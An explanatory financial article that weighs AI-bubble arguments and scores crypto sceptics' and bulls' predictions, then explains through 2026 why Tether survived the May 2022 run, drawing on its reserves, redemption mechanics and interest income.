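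### Funding, the spread of losses and timing

The first camp argues that the hyperscalers' older businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, can pay for much of the AI buildout. If AI disappoints, these companies can cut spending and will have more cash the next year. The second camp thinks this is becoming less true. In *bubbel trubbel*, the economist Jared Bernstein says he was not yet worried about heavy borrowing when he first wrote about an AI bubble in October 2025, but he is now.

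Debt makes any fall in a company's value worse for shareholders. Suppose the $50 billion company in the table owes $20 billion, so its shares are worth $30 billion. If the company's value halves to $25 billion, the shares are worth only $5 billion, a loss of 83%. If its value falls to $11 billion, the shares are worthless and the lenders lose money too. How close an AI company is to that point depends on how much it owes and earns.

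If lenders escape losses, the damage to the wider economy could be modest. Redwood estimates that a fall in share prices would take about 0.4% off US output by making people feel poorer and spend less, and that a 10% cut in AI investment might take off another 0.1%. Early evidence supported her view. Yardeni (2026), in *US MARKETS CALL*, noted in the first week of November that an S&P 500 index that counts every company equally was still near its record high while AI shares were falling. But Yardeni's firm was optimistic about shares, and defaults usually come after prices fall.

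The second camp expects losses to spread through debt and forced sales. In *Will the AI Bubble Trigger a Financial Crisis?* (2025), the law professor Hilary Allen compares the US financial system to a tinderbox. In one of her scenarios, an AI crash destroys confidence in crypto and causes runs on stablecoins. Stablecoin issuers then have to withdraw cash from banks and sell US government debt quickly, which spreads the trouble to the banks and the government debt market. Allen presents this as a possibility and doesn't estimate its probability.

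The camps also differ on whether anyone can date the fall. Sløk gave no date, as Tom's Hardware's *AI bubble is worse than the dot-com crash that erased trillions* noted. Nvidia had just passed $2 trillion when he gave his first warning and was worth twice that when he repeated it 17 months later. In February 2026 Lichtenberg reported that Higgins's firm expected the bubble to burst in 2027, and in August Hayes predicted that it would peak in 2027. US shares began to fall in October 2026, earlier than either had forecast, though both could still be right if shares recover.

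## Which crypto predictions failed and which came true

At the start of January 2021, with bitcoin at a record $33,000, Amy Castor asked other crypto sceptics what they expected that year. Their answers, collected in *Nocoiner predictions*, are unusually good evidence because she published them before anyone knew the outcome and included people who refused to forecast.

Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher in Berkeley, said 2021 would be "the year the music stops". Nouriel Roubini, an economist who had warned of the 2008 financial crisis, said the bitcoin bubble would burst in 2021 when regulators or prosecutors acted. Frances Coppola, a writer who had worked in banking, guessed that a crash would come "maybe about June". Castor expected bitcoin to fall to its early 2020 price, around $7,500, or lower. She gave no date for that, but she expected prosecutors to indict Tether's operators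 before the end of 2021.

The others were more careful. Jorge Stolfi, a Brazilian computer scientist, said he couldn't forecast a market that was "100% irrational". David Golumbia, who had written a book on bitcoin's politics, called predicting bubbles a fool's game. David Gerard said he could predict Tether's end, but he had earlier predicted it for December 2017 and been wrong.

Bitcoin went on to reach $69,000 in November 2021, and nobody indicted Tether's operators. Coppola came closest to being right, because bitcoin lost more than half its price between mid-April and late June that year. But it had risen so much since January that the low was only a little below the price when she spoke. Castor had also advised readers to sell. That looked like a mistake in November 2021, good advice a year later, when bitcoin was at $15,500, and a mistake again in 2025, when it passed $120,000. Since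 then it has fallen by about two thirds, to a low of $40,906.74 on 5 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74, On Course for Worst Week* (2026). At that price, a reader who held instead of selling has earned less than 4% a year.

Sceptics broadly expected a large stablecoin to collapse and bitcoin to fall with it, and this happened in May 2022, about a year later than they predicted. The narrower prediction that Tether would collapse next and bitcoin would never recover was wrong. Many of the people now called wrong about crypto correctly predicted the initial fall but were mistaken about what would follow, and some never made the narrower prediction.

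### Accusing Tether and predicting its collapse

Tether's critics said that the company had lied about its reserves, and many also predicted that it would collapse. These claims should be judged separately, because a company can lie about its reserves and survive. The evidence of lying is strong. The finance writer Patrick McKenzie notes in *Stablecoins and shenanigans, with Zeke Faux* that US regulators found Tether had enough ordinary money to cover its tokens on only 27.6% of days in a 26-month sample from 2016 to 2018.

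*The Bit Short*, an anonymous essay from January 2021, accused Tether of propping up the price of bitcoin with tokens that weren't backed by real dollars. Readers took it as a forecast of an imminent crash. Shylock Holmes' *Tether* (2021) summarised it that way and disagreed, arguing that Tether was risky but probably for other reasons. In a cryptography mailing list post also titled *The Bit Short*, jrzx (2021) replied to a summary of the essay that "Tether will vanish very soon." Kofinas, who discussed the essay on his podcast *Hidden Forces*, also pointed listeners to a debate over whether the authorities would probably crush Tether within two years, a period that had ended by early 2023.

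Hindenburg Research, a firm that investigates companies for fraud, offered up to $1 million in October 2021 for undisclosed details about Tether's reserves. The firm only expressed doubts about the reserves and called for full disclosure, though people sometimes count this as a failed prediction. It said it had no bets for or against Tether or any cryptocurrency. Its founder, Nathan Anderson, apparently went further and predicted that Tether's two public faces would end 2022 in handcuffs, according to *Why is bitcoin dropping in price?* (Castor, 2022).

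In March 2022, The Block's *US hedge fund Fir Tree attempts to short tether* (2022) described a bet against Tether that the fund expected could pay off within 12 months. Tether then held about $24 billion of commercial paper, which is short-term company debt. BNN Bloomberg reported that Fir Tree believed much of it came from Chinese property developers, who were in serious trouble. Protos presented the bet as a forecast of collapse in its headline, *Hedge fund shorts Tether, expects it to collapse in the next year*.

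That overstates what such a bet tells us. A short seller borrows a token, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less. Tether rarely trades much above a dollar, so the main cost is the fee for borrowing it. Suppose the fee is 5 cents a year and a collapse would take the price down to 50 cents. The bet breaks even if the chance of a collapse within the year is 10%, so a fund could make it while thinking that Tether would probably survive. Other funds made similar bets in 2022. One of them, Valiant, got out because it was worried about its collateral, according to Hedgeweek. Betting on a financial collapse carries this risk because the firm that is supposed to pay you may collapse too.

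McKenzie made one of the most serious accusations when he wrote on his own site, in Kalzumeus (2019), that Tether was the internal accounting system for "the largest fraud since Madoff". In May 2022 he made a more precise argument in Kalzumeus (2022). By Tether's own figures, it had $82.42 billion in assets and owed $82.26 billion, which left a cushion of about $162 million. A 0.2% fall in the value of the assets would use that up, and McKenzie argued that Tether had needed new capital. He was questioning Tether's solvency and gave no date for a collapse. In early 2025 he joked that events had "decisively disproven" his comparison with Madoff, because Tether had become bigger than Madoff ever was, but he didn't withdraw the accusation.

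The Bloomberg reporter Zeke Faux spent two years looking for Tether's money and published *Number Go Up* in 2023. McKenzie, in *A review of Number Go Up, on crypto shenanigans* (Bits about Money), praised the reporting but said that Faux had set out to expose Tether and failed. Central Banking's *Book notes* also found little insight into Tether in the book. Faux's forecast for crypto in general was wrong. He said in an October 2023 interview that "this whole thing is over" and would never rise again (*Transcript*, Ritholtz, 2023). Bitcoin was then worth less than half its record price, and it set a new record within five months. But in the same interview Faux said that Tether had held up well, and that he would hesitate to bet against bitcoin because its followers loved it so much. By early 2025 he told McKenzie that he was inclined to believe Tether now had all the money.

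Castor and Gerard did worst on Tether because they kept setting deadlines. For 2023, they predicted that either Tether or Binance, the largest crypto exchange, was likely to fail, and they thought Binance was more likely to. At the end of the year, Castor and Gerard (2023) admitted in *Amy and David's sure-fire analyst predictions on crypto for 2024!* that neither had failed, but added that the US authorities had "co-opted" both companies, "which is halfway there". Being co-opted does not partly fulfil a prediction that one of them would fail. For 2024, they moved the arrest of Tether's executives from their forecasts to a list of things they would like to see.

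| Who and when | Claim about Tether | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerard, 2017 | It would go down | December 2017 | Wrong |
| McKenzie, October 2019 | It was part of a huge fraud | None | An accusation, not a forecast |
| jrzx, January 2021 | It would vanish | "Very soon" | Wrong |
| Castor, January 2021 | Prosecutors would indict its operators | End of 2021 | Wrong |
| Hindenburg Research, October 2021 | Its reserves were doubtful | None | An accusation, not a forecast |
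| Anderson, as reported by Castor | Its public faces would be in handcuffs | End of 2022 | Wrong |
| Fir Tree, March 2022 | A bet against it could pay off | March 2023 | The token was still worth about $1 |
| Castor and Gerard, for 2023 | It or Binance was likely to go down | End of 2023 | Wrong |

Tether had more than $130 billion of tokens outstanding by early 2025, up from about $83 billion in May 2022. It survived partly because it could repay customers who wanted their dollars back in 2022, and partly because higher interest rates then made its reserves very profitable. Neither fact shows whether the older accusations were true.

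### Worth exactly zero

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader known for his books on rare events, argued in *Bitcoin, Currencies, and Fragility* (2021) that bitcoin is worth exactly zero. Since bitcoin pays no income, each buyer relies on finding someone to sell to later. If everyone knew that bitcoin would be worthless on some future date, nobody would buy it the day before. Then nobody would buy it two days before either, and so on back to the present.

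The argument also works without a known date. Suppose bitcoin has a probability π of dying in any given year, and its owners require a yearly return of r. To make the risk worthwhile, the price must grow each year that bitcoin survives by a factor of

(1 + r) / (1 − π)

If investors require a 5% return and bitcoin has a 2% chance of dying each year, its price has to rise about 7.1% a year forever. The price would rise almost a thousandfold in a century, and bitcoin would eventually be worth more than the rest of the world economy. Since this is impossible, Taleb concludes that even a tiny yearly chance of death makes bitcoin worth nothing today.

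This argument requires buyers to think infinitely far ahead and to expect everyone else to do the same. Someone who plans to sell in two years may not care what happens in 2120. Bitcoin may also have some value because people can use it to move money without a bank, just as gold has some value because people use it in jewellery. Taleb accepts this point about gold, but he thinks bitcoin has failed as a currency.

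Even if Taleb is right about bitcoin's true value, his argument doesn't help anyone decide when to sell, because by his reasoning bitcoin is overpriced at $1 as well as at $69,000. He set no deadline, so the later record prices don't refute him. A crash to $1 would not have proved his reasoning correct either.

Taleb wrote that bitcoin's value depends on its being hacker-proof forever, and the danger of hacking has recently become more concrete. On 3 December 2026 bitcoin's price fell by almost 14% after US security agencies urged upgrades to the encryption that protects cryptocurrencies and other services (BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026)). So buyers do care about the risk that bitcoin will fail, but they responded to a higher risk by paying less, whereas Taleb's argument implies that they should already have been paying nothing.

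His claim that bitcoin would not protect investors in a panic was more accurate. Bitcoin had dropped further than the stock market in March 2020, and it fell alongside technology shares in 2022. On 5 May that year, before TerraUSD lost its peg, Castor noted that bitcoin was down 27% since January, Alphabet 20% and Meta 34%.

Two European Central Bank officials, Bindseil and Schaaf (2022), made a milder forecast on 30 November 2022. They wrote in *Bitcoin's last stand* that bitcoin's recent stability around $20,000 was probably "an artificially induced last gasp before the road to irrelevance". They set no deadline. They were giving their own views, though news reports often attribute the forecast to the bank.

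Their timing was bad, since bitcoin had just passed its lowest price of the crash. Even after the fall of December 2026, it was worth about 2.4 times what it had been when they wrote. "Irrelevance" could mean something other than price, and part of their case, that people hardly ever used bitcoin for legal purchases, can stay true while the price rises. But they also said the price was pure speculation and needed new money, and readers could reasonably take them to mean that the money would not come. It did come, much of it through investment funds that US regulators approved in January 2024.

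### Price targets in both directions

Bitcoin's supporters also have a poor record with price targets. John McAfee, who founded an antivirus company, predicted $1 million by the end of 2020. The venture capitalist Tim Draper predicted $250,000 by 2022. PlanB, an anonymous analyst with a large following, published what he called worst-case prices for each month of the second half of 2021. His forecasts did well for the first few months, then missed by a wide margin.

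Some of the bearish forecasts came from people inside finance and crypto. David Marcus, who had run PayPal and then Facebook's crypto project, expected no recovery in 2023 (Mollman, 2022, *The Crypto Winter will last through 2023 and maybe 2024*). Fund manager Mark Mobius correctly predicted in May 2022 that bitcoin would drop to $20,000, and then predicted $10,000 for 2023, according to Fortune (2022). Carol Alexander, a finance professor at Sussex University, had expected the price to drop that low in 2022.

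| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast for bitcoin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | 2017 | $1 million by the end of 2020 | About $29,000 |
| Draper | 2018 | $250,000 by 2022 | Below $17,000 at the end of 2022 |
| Roubini | January 2021 | The bubble bursts in 2021 | Record of $69,000 that November |
| PlanB | June 2021 | At least $135,000 in December 2021 | Below $60,000 all month |
| Alexander | December 2021 | As low as $10,000 in 2022 | Low of about $15,500 |
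| Mobius | May 2022 | $20,000 | Right within weeks |
| Mobius | December 2022 | $10,000 in 2023 | Never below $16,000 in 2023 |
| Marcus | December 2022 | No crypto recovery in 2023 | Bitcoin's price more than doubled |
| Castor and Gerard | For 2023 | Further falls | Bitcoin's price more than doubled |

The bulls made the largest errors. Draper's target was about 15 times the price at the end of 2022, while Alexander's was about a third below that year's low. She also got the direction right, and anyone who followed her advice would have avoided a loss of about two thirds. The forecasts for 2023 all wrongly assumed that a market that had just fallen would keep falling. Mobius made one of them, seven months after a forecast that proved right.

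Public statements were also a poor guide to what people were doing with their money. The investor Peter Thiel attacked Warren Buffett at a bitcoin conference in 2022 for doubting the currency. Faux says it came out only later that Thiel's fund had sold its crypto. Few bulls admitted error as directly as Mike Novogratz, who runs the crypto firm Galaxy Digital and had supported LUNA so strongly that he called himself a "Lunatic". In July 2022 he said he had been "darn wrong" about the credit crisis that followed LUNA's collapse (Locke (2022), in *One-time 'Lunatic' crypto booster Mike Novogratz says he was 'darn wrong'*).

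### Warnings that came true

Kevin Zhou, who ran the crypto hedge fund Galois Capital, criticised Terra's founder Do Kwon and warned of "systemic risk" well before TerraUSD collapsed. Blockworks' *In 2022, These Crypto Skeptics Turned Out To Be Right* (2022) listed him among the year's winners. But he missed the problems at FTX, where his fund kept a large part of its money. The fund lost access to that money in November 2022 and closed a few months later.

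Castor wrote at the start of 2022 that regulators feared runs on stablecoins. She was thinking mainly of Tether and of Circle, which issues a rival stablecoin called USDC. The run came four months later on TerraUSD, so she was right about the danger but wrong about the issuer. On 5 May, two days before the large withdrawals from Anchor, she wrote that conditions were ripe for a collapse but that she didn't think "the Big Crash" was happening yet. Her reasons for expecting a collapse were sound enough, but she couldn't have predicted from them that it would start that weekend.

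In September 2021 Gary Gensler, then head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warned of trouble on "lending platforms" and "trading platforms" and said many people would get hurt. Celsius and Voyager went bankrupt in July 2022, and FTX followed in November. Hindenburg had quoted the warning in its announcement about Tether, which turned out to be safer for its customers than the lenders and exchanges Gensler had warned about.

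Sceptics were much worse at spotting the fraud at FTX. Faux thought FTX encouraged people to gamble, but he didn't suspect that Sam Bankman-Fried was taking the customers' money. When he met Tether's chief executive in the Bahamas, he asked why Tether couldn't be as open as Bankman-Fried, who had let him wander around the office and seemed to have nothing to hide. Faux said he had been more suspicious of Celsius, whose founder told him in 2021 that it paid up to 18% interest. But he described that reaction after Celsius had failed, and he may be remembering more doubt than he had at the time.

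Castor and Gerard's forecasts for 2023 were more accurate about banks than about Tether. They said that US banks which had courted crypto clients would face severe restrictions or even closure, and Silvergate and Signature had both closed by mid-March. They also expected customers to withdraw much of the money in USDC, which they considered one of the few stablecoins backed by real dollars. USDC's supply halved that year, while Tether, which they considered a fraud, grew.

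They were broadly right about NFTs as well. An NFT, or non-fungible token, is a blockchain record that usually points to a digital picture. Castor had predicted that the craze would fade like earlier ones and that regulators would help to end it. At the peak, a picture from the Bored Ape Yacht Club series could cost around $500,000. Faux bought one from a cheaper related series for $20,000 in 2022, about two weeks after the going price was $40,000. News that the SEC was investigating the company behind the pictures came only that October, so Castor was right that the craze would fade but probably wrong about the main cause.

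New investment in crypto companies also fell, as many sceptics had predicted. Bindseil and Schaaf put venture investment in crypto at $17.9 billion by mid-July 2022. In the first half of 2026 it was $10.8 billion. The two counts may not cover quite the same companies, but they suggest that startup funding never fully recovered. Someone who said in 2022 that money was leaving crypto would have been largely right about startups but wrong about bitcoin, which went on to new records.

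### Why obituary lists are poor evidence

Bitcoin's supporters often cite lists of "bitcoin obituaries", articles declaring it dead. The best-known list, from the site 99Bitcoins, has more than 400 entries. Supporters argue that because bitcoin still exists, its critics must be hopeless forecasters.

The lists can't show that. The people who compile them believe in bitcoin, and they have no reason to include a critic who correctly warned about Celsius or a supporter who promised that it would reach $250,000. One persistent critic can supply many entries. The lists also mix forecasts with insults and opinions about bitcoin's worth. For example, Castor quotes a *Financial Times* headline that called bitcoin "worse than a Madoff-style Ponzi scheme". The headline gives no price or date, and a Ponzi scheme can run for decades, as Madoff's did.

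Critics can be just as generous in judging their own predictions. In early 2023, Castor and Gerard counted the collapse of TerraUSD as a success for Castor's forecast that regulators would put pressure on stablecoin companies. A run by TerraUSD's own depositors caused the collapse, and regulators had nothing to do with it. Blockworks' list of vindicated sceptics has the opposite fault to the obituaries, because Blockworks chose people after they had been proved right.

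Gerard deserves credit for doubting that the crash would end crypto, though neither kind of list would record it. In May 2022, after TerraUSD collapsed and as bitcoin was falling, he introduced his guide to the crash by asking whether this was the end of crypto and answering, "We should be so lucky."

### Which kinds of claim did well

The best forecasts named a company and pointed to a problem that outsiders could measure. Anyone could see that Anchor was paying out more than it earned. At a shortfall of $6 million a day, the $510 million added to its reserve in February 2022 would have lasted 85 days, a rough estimate of how long the scheme could continue without another rescue. The banks' crypto clients were known, and everyone could see them failing. These forecasts still needed some luck with timing, because a rescue could postpone the collapse, as Terraform's did in 2021.

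Predictions that named a company were much less useful when the company kept its accounts private. In July 2021 Castor thought Binance was probably insolvent because it had sharply cut the amount that unidentified customers could withdraw. She also considered that it might be trying to obey money-laundering rules. Binance later pleaded guilty to breaking such rules, and it is still in business. Secrecy was good evidence that Binance and Tether had something to hide, but it didn't show how much money was missing, if any, or whether customers would ask for their money back. FTX kept its accounts private too, but people worried less because its founder was friendly and let reporters move freely around the office.

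In 2022, crypto losses mostly spread through loans, as they did from Three Arrows to its lenders. Many critics seem to have expected the most dishonest-looking company to fail next, but a list of who had lent to whom would have been a more useful guide. Much of that lending, however, became public only in the bankruptcy filings.

Both sides did badly at forecasting the price of bitcoin. Their forecasts depended on how many people would want to buy it, at what price, and by when, and neither side had a good way to estimate that. Castor and Gerard's list for 2024 was right about two official decisions but wrong about investor demand. They predicted that the SEC would approve funds holding bitcoin, which it did in January, and that Binance's founder would probably go to jail, and a judge gave him four months. In both cases, the officials had already shown what they were likely to do. Castor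 and Gerard also predicted that the new funds would flop, but investors put tens of billions of dollars into them that year, and bitcoin ended the year above $90,000.

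## Why Tether survived

Tether's critics had good evidence that it had lied about its reserves. But a stablecoin issuer fails only when customers ask for more money than it can raise in time, and that didn't happen to Tether in 2022.

### The evidence against Tether

Tether shares its owners and managers with the crypto exchange Bitfinex. In 2018 Bitfinex lost access to about $850 million that it had handed to a payment processor in Panama, and it covered the shortfall with hundreds of millions of dollars from Tether's reserves. Neither company told its customers. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, said they had "recklessly and unlawfully covered-up massive financial losses", according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Exchange Bitfinex Settles With New York to End Probe* (2021). In February 2021 the companies settled for $18.5 million without admitting or denying wrongdoing. The trade publication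 Banking Dive reported that Tether also had to publish the composition of its reserves every quarter for two years.

The New York investigators had also looked at 2017, when Tether had no bank access for months. ACAMS's *New York Settlement Outlines Cryptocurrency's Early Banking Odyssey* reports that Tether was then backed by up to $61.5 million in a trust account and a claim to $382 million in Bitfinex's account. Customers who thought Tether held their dollars were mostly relying on Bitfinex to hand them over.

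In October 2021 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, fined Tether $41 million. It found that Tether had held enough ordinary money to back its tokens on only 27.6% of the days in a 26-month sample. CFTC (2021) also found that Tether had mixed its reserves with Bitfinex's money, and that the two companies had left funds with outsiders under at least 29 unwritten arrangements. When Tether hired accountants to check its reserves on a day it had chosen, Bitfinex moved more than $382 million into Tether's account beforehand.

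Tether replied that there was no finding that its tokens were unbacked, "simply that the reserves were not all in cash" and in a bank account in its own name, according to Finance Magnates' *Bitfinex and Tether Fined $42.5 Million for Misleading Claims on USDT*. That is a fair point about the 27.6%, because the CFTC counted only government-issued money in Tether's accounts, but it is much less persuasive for late 2018, when the other assets included a loan to an exchange that had just lost access to $850 million. Gerard thought the New York settlement was the best deal the companies could have had but did not clear Tether. The two fines totaled $59.5 million, about two days of Tether's 2025 profit.

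Tether's first quarterly report gave critics a new concern, because it showed that about half of the reserves were in commercial paper in March 2021, and Tether wouldn't name the borrowers. Documents that the news site CoinDesk obtained from New York in 2023 showed that Tether had held debt from several large Chinese state-owned banks. Fir Tree's suspicion about China was therefore partly right, but a state-owned bank was much less likely to default than a property developer.

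Tether had no audit either. It published attestations, in which an accountant compares a company's assets with its debts on a single day. Auditors examine a whole year of transactions, so it is harder for a company to pass an audit by bringing in $382 million just for the check.

### Who could ask for their money back

Most people who own USDT, Tether's dollar token, can't exchange it for dollars with Tether itself. The company redeems tokens only for customers whose identity it has checked, and in 2022 it required at least $100,000 per redemption and charged 0.1% or $1,000, whichever was more. Everyone else has to sell to a buyer on an exchange, which may lower the token's price but doesn't reduce Tether's reserves.

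Tether pays out reserves when a verified customer buys tokens below $1 and redeems them. At 95 cents, a million tokens cost $950,000. Tether pays $1 million less its $1,000 fee, so the customer makes $49,000. A trade of this size is profitable at any price below 99.9 cents. On the minimum redemption the fee is 1%, so the price has to be below 99 cents. As long as traders believe that Tether will pay, their buying limits how far the price falls.

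In November 2026 USD1, a smaller stablecoin than Tether, briefly fell to 94 cents, and traders again bought tokens below a dollar and redeemed them at face value. EconoTimes' *Jump Crypto Redeems More Than 43.26 Million USD1* (2026) describes the trading firm Jump Crypto doing this.

Yiming Ma, Yao Zeng and Anthony Lee Zhang found in *Stablecoin Runs and the Centralization of Arbitrage* that only about six customers redeemed USDT in an average month, compared with more than 500 for its rival USDC. They argue that having so few redeemers lets the price move further from a dollar but makes a run less likely, because holders who sell in a hurry get a bad price and so have less reason to rush.

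Tether's terms also allowed it to delay redemptions if it couldn't sell its reserves, or to pay customers in reserve assets, so it could have stopped paying dollars without breaking its contract. The company would have avoided selling at a loss, but traders would have lost their reason to buy at 95 cents, and the price would probably have dropped much further.

### The run of May 2022

On 12 May 2022, as TerraUSD collapsed, USDT fell to about 95 cents on several exchanges. Tether kept redeeming tokens at a dollar, and the price recovered to nearly that level within a day or two. Customers withdrew around $10 billion in less than two weeks. By July the supply had dropped from about $83 billion to about $66 billion, so Tether had redeemed about a fifth of its tokens.

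Tether reported holding about $39 billion in US Treasury bills at the end of March. These are loans to the US government that mature within a year, and even in a crisis many buyers will pay close to face value for them. The bills alone were worth more than twice the $17 billion that customers later withdrew. Tether also held about $20 billion of commercial paper, which was harder to sell but would be repaid within months unless the borrowers defaulted. It cut this to $8.5 billion by the end of June and to zero by October.

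McKenzie's worry about solvency was still reasonable. Tether's assets exceeded its liabilities by only $162 million, so a 0.8% loss on its commercial paper would have made it insolvent. According to a rumour in June, the paper was trading at a 30% discount, which would have meant a loss of about $6 billion. Tether denied it, and no such loss has come to light. But even if the rumour had been true and Tether had been insolvent, its Treasury bills would have been enough to pay every redemption that spring and summer on time.

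At least one of Tether's loans was safer than its critics feared. Tether had lent hundreds of millions of dollars to Celsius, the savings platform that failed in the summer of 2022, but it held bitcoin as collateral and sold nearly 40,000 bitcoin that June to recover its money. Celsius's creditors later sued over the sale, and Tether agreed in 2025 to pay them about $300 million.

Timing also helped, because the critics of early 2021 had described a weaker company than the one that faced the run. In March 2021, when they were most confident, Treasury bills made up only about 2% of Tether's reserves. A year later, the share was 48%. If customers had withdrawn a fifth of their money in early 2021, Tether would have had to raise it from bank deposits and commercial paper, and might have struggled. The reports that New York forced Tether to publish, and the criticism that followed them, probably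 encouraged the move into bills, so the critics may have helped to prevent the collapse they had predicted.

### How interest can fill a hole

Higher interest rates then gave Tether a way to repair its finances, whatever state they had been in. An example with a made-up issuer and invented numbers shows how this works.

Suppose the issuer owes its holders 100 and has 90 in Treasury bills and 10 in riskier assets. The risky assets lose 30%, so the issuer has 97 in assets and is short by 3. Frightened holders redeem 20, and the issuer sells bills to pay them in full. It now owes 80 and has 70 in bills and 7 in risky assets, so the gap is still 3. The remaining bills earn 5% a year, or 3.5, and the issuer keeps all of it. If the issuer has no other costs and its owners take nothing out, the gap closes in about ten months.

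The result depends on how many holders redeem their tokens. If the holders of 95 tokens had asked for their money, the issuer would have run out of bills after redeeming 90 and had to sell its risky assets too. The last holders would have got less than a dollar for each token. But if enough holders stay, nobody loses anything by waiting.

The interest rate matters just as much. At 0.5%, about what short-term bills paid in early 2022, the same gap would take more than eight years to close. The gap would never close if the issuer had to pay its holders 5%, because it would owe interest on 80 while earning it on only 70.

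The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023. The increase came too late to help Tether in May 2022, when its Treasury bills earned little and it survived by selling them. By late 2023, Tether was reporting more than $1 billion in profit for a single quarter and reserves $3.2 billion above what it owed, according to Fortune (2023), which warned that readers had to take these figures largely on faith.

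The same rate rises had helped push bitcoin down, and many critics expected them to ruin crypto companies. They did ruin several that had borrowed or promised high returns. But Tether paid its holders no interest and lent their money to the US government, so each rise increased its income. Holders could have earned 5% by buying Treasury bills themselves, but many stayed because they wanted dollars they could use on crypto exchanges, or in countries where dollars are hard to get.

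### How USDC lost its peg

Circle, which issues USDC, had a better reputation than Tether and disclosed more about its reserves. But in March 2023 USDC fell further below a dollar than Tether's token had the year before.

Circle kept $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on Friday 10 March. Circle disclosed the amount that night, and USDC fell as low as 86 cents over the weekend, according to CoinLab's *Stablecoin depeg explained*. If Circle had lost all of that money, its remaining reserves would still have been worth almost 92 cents a token, so fear of losses doesn't fully explain the price. Circle also couldn't pay redemptions until the banks opened on Monday, and nobody knew what might happen before then. On Sunday evening the US government guaranteed all deposits at the failed bank, and USDC was back near a dollar the next day.

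Silicon Valley Bank got into trouble because it owned long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When rates rise by one percentage point, a ten-year bond loses about 8% of its price, while a three-month bill loses about 0.25%, and the government repays the bill in full within weeks. The rate increases that caused Circle's bank to fail therefore had almost no effect on the value of Tether's bills.

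Some USDC holders moved to USDT that weekend, and USDT traded slightly above a dollar. USDC's issuer had told them exactly where its money was, whereas regulators had fined USDT's issuer for lying. Switching still made sense if they cared mainly about getting a dollar that weekend.

### Did Tether hold up bitcoin's price?

The prediction that Tether's collapse would make bitcoin's price collapse too drew on *Is Bitcoin Really Untethered?* by John Griffin and Amin Shams, which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2020. They traced transfers of bitcoin and Tether's coin, USDT, between March 2017 and March 2018, when bitcoin's price rose more than tenfold and then fell by over half. A single large trader on Bitfinex seemed to be buying bitcoin with newly issued USDT after prices fell, often just below round numbers, and prices tended to rise afterwards. The 95 hours after the heaviest flows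 were 1% of the period but accounted for about 59% of bitcoin's total gain.

A rich customer who likes to buy after price falls could innocently produce a similar pattern. Griffin and Shams therefore also tested what happened to bitcoin's price at the end of the month. If Tether was issuing tokens without receiving dollars, it would need dollars then, when it might have to show its reserves, and it could get them by selling bitcoin. Bitcoin did tend to fall at the end of months in which Tether had issued many tokens. A customer who was just buying after price falls would have had no reason to cause that.

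Other researchers got different results. Wang Chun Wei, in *The impact of Tether grants on Bitcoin* (2018), found that new issues of USDT did not predict bitcoin's returns, though trading increased afterward. Richard Lyons and Ganesh Viswanath-Natraj argued in *What Keeps Stablecoins Stable?* that Tether issued more when demand pushed USDT above a dollar, and found no sign that this drove up crypto prices. Tether made a similar argument and called Griffin and Shams's work flawed.

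The studies are more compatible than they seem. Wei looked at when Tether created tokens, which could be days before anyone used them, while Griffin and Shams followed the tokens to the exchanges. Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj covered a longer period, and one trader could have pushed up the price in 2017 even if ordinary customers accounted for most of the demand later. The case for manipulation in 2017 is therefore fairly good, but it has little bearing on 2022. Once real dollars backed the tokens, someone who bought bitcoin with USDT was bringing real money into the market. Because Tether survived, nobody knows how its failure would have affected bitcoin.

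### Tether at the end of 2026

Tether is now more than twice as large as it was in May 2022. It reported profits above $10 billion for 2025 and about $186 billion of tokens at the end of that year. *Tether Made $1.5 Billion in Q3 and Doubled Its Reserve Cushion* (Daodu, 2026) gives a profit of $4.5 billion for the first nine months of 2026, a slower pace than in 2025.

| Date | Owed, mostly to token holders | Treasury bills, as a share of that | Reserves above what it owed |
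|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | $82.3 billion | 48% | $0.16 billion (0.2%) |
| December 2025 | $186.5 billion | 65% | $6.3 billion (3.4%) |
| September 2026 | $183.5 billion | 72% | $7.95 billion (4.3%) |

The cushion has fluctuated. Tether reported $8.23 billion in March 2026, but by June it had fallen to $4.1 billion. It then rose by almost $3.9 billion in a quarter when Tether earned $1.5 billion. The rest must have come from gains Tether didn't count as profit, new money, or assets it moved into the reserves, and the headline figures don't show which.

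The audit finally came in August 2026, when KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, confirmed that it had given Tether's 2025 accounts an unqualified opinion, meaning it considered them fair in all important respects (Investing.com's *Tether completes first full independent audit from KPMG* (2026)). According to Fortune (2026), KPMG's staff spent weeks checking gold bars in a Swiss vault, and found that reserves exceeded debts by $6.8 billion. An audit is much better evidence than an attestation, and this one makes a large shortfall in the 2025 accounts unlikely.

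But Tether hasn't published the accounts or KPMG's opinion letter. The Defiant's *Tether Clears First Full Audit From KPMG Without Publishing the Statements* notes that KPMG also worked to a different standard from the one US law sets for licensed stablecoin issuers. Before the audit, Tether had been trying to raise up to $20 billion at a $500 billion valuation, and some investors refused to take part without one. Bloomberg Law's *Tether’s Landmark Fundraise on Hold as Crypto Giant Seeks Audit* (2026) reported in March that others were willing to invest anyway.

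The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings scores a stablecoin's ability to hold its peg from 1 (best) to 5. It gave Tether a 4 in its *Stablecoin Stability Assessment* (2024), then cut the score to 5 in November 2025, citing the growth in risky assets (*Tether (USDT) Stablecoin Stability Assessment At 5 (Weak)*, 2025). These had gone from 17% to 24% of reserves in a year, according to DL News' *S&P downgrades Tether’s stability rating to ‘weak’*. Bitcoin alone was worth 5.6% of the tokens in circulation, while Tether's total reserves exceeded the value of those tokens by 3.9%. On those figures, a 70% fall in bitcoin would have wiped out the excess even if nothing else lost value.

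Bitcoin has since fallen about two thirds from its peak. Daniel Walker of Radar Digital (2026) estimated on 23 November that falls in gold and bitcoin since September would have cut the cushion from $7.95 billion to $3.29 billion, leaving aside any interest earned or assets traded. Bitcoin then dropped from about $59,000 on 25 November to below $41,000 on 5 December. If Tether still has the roughly 96,000 bitcoin it had around the start of the year, that drop cost it another $1.7 billion. Two months of profit at the recent rate would restore about $1 billion. So the cushion may now be around $2.5 billion, or about 1.5% of the value of the tokens, though gold prices and payments to Tether's owners could change this a good deal.

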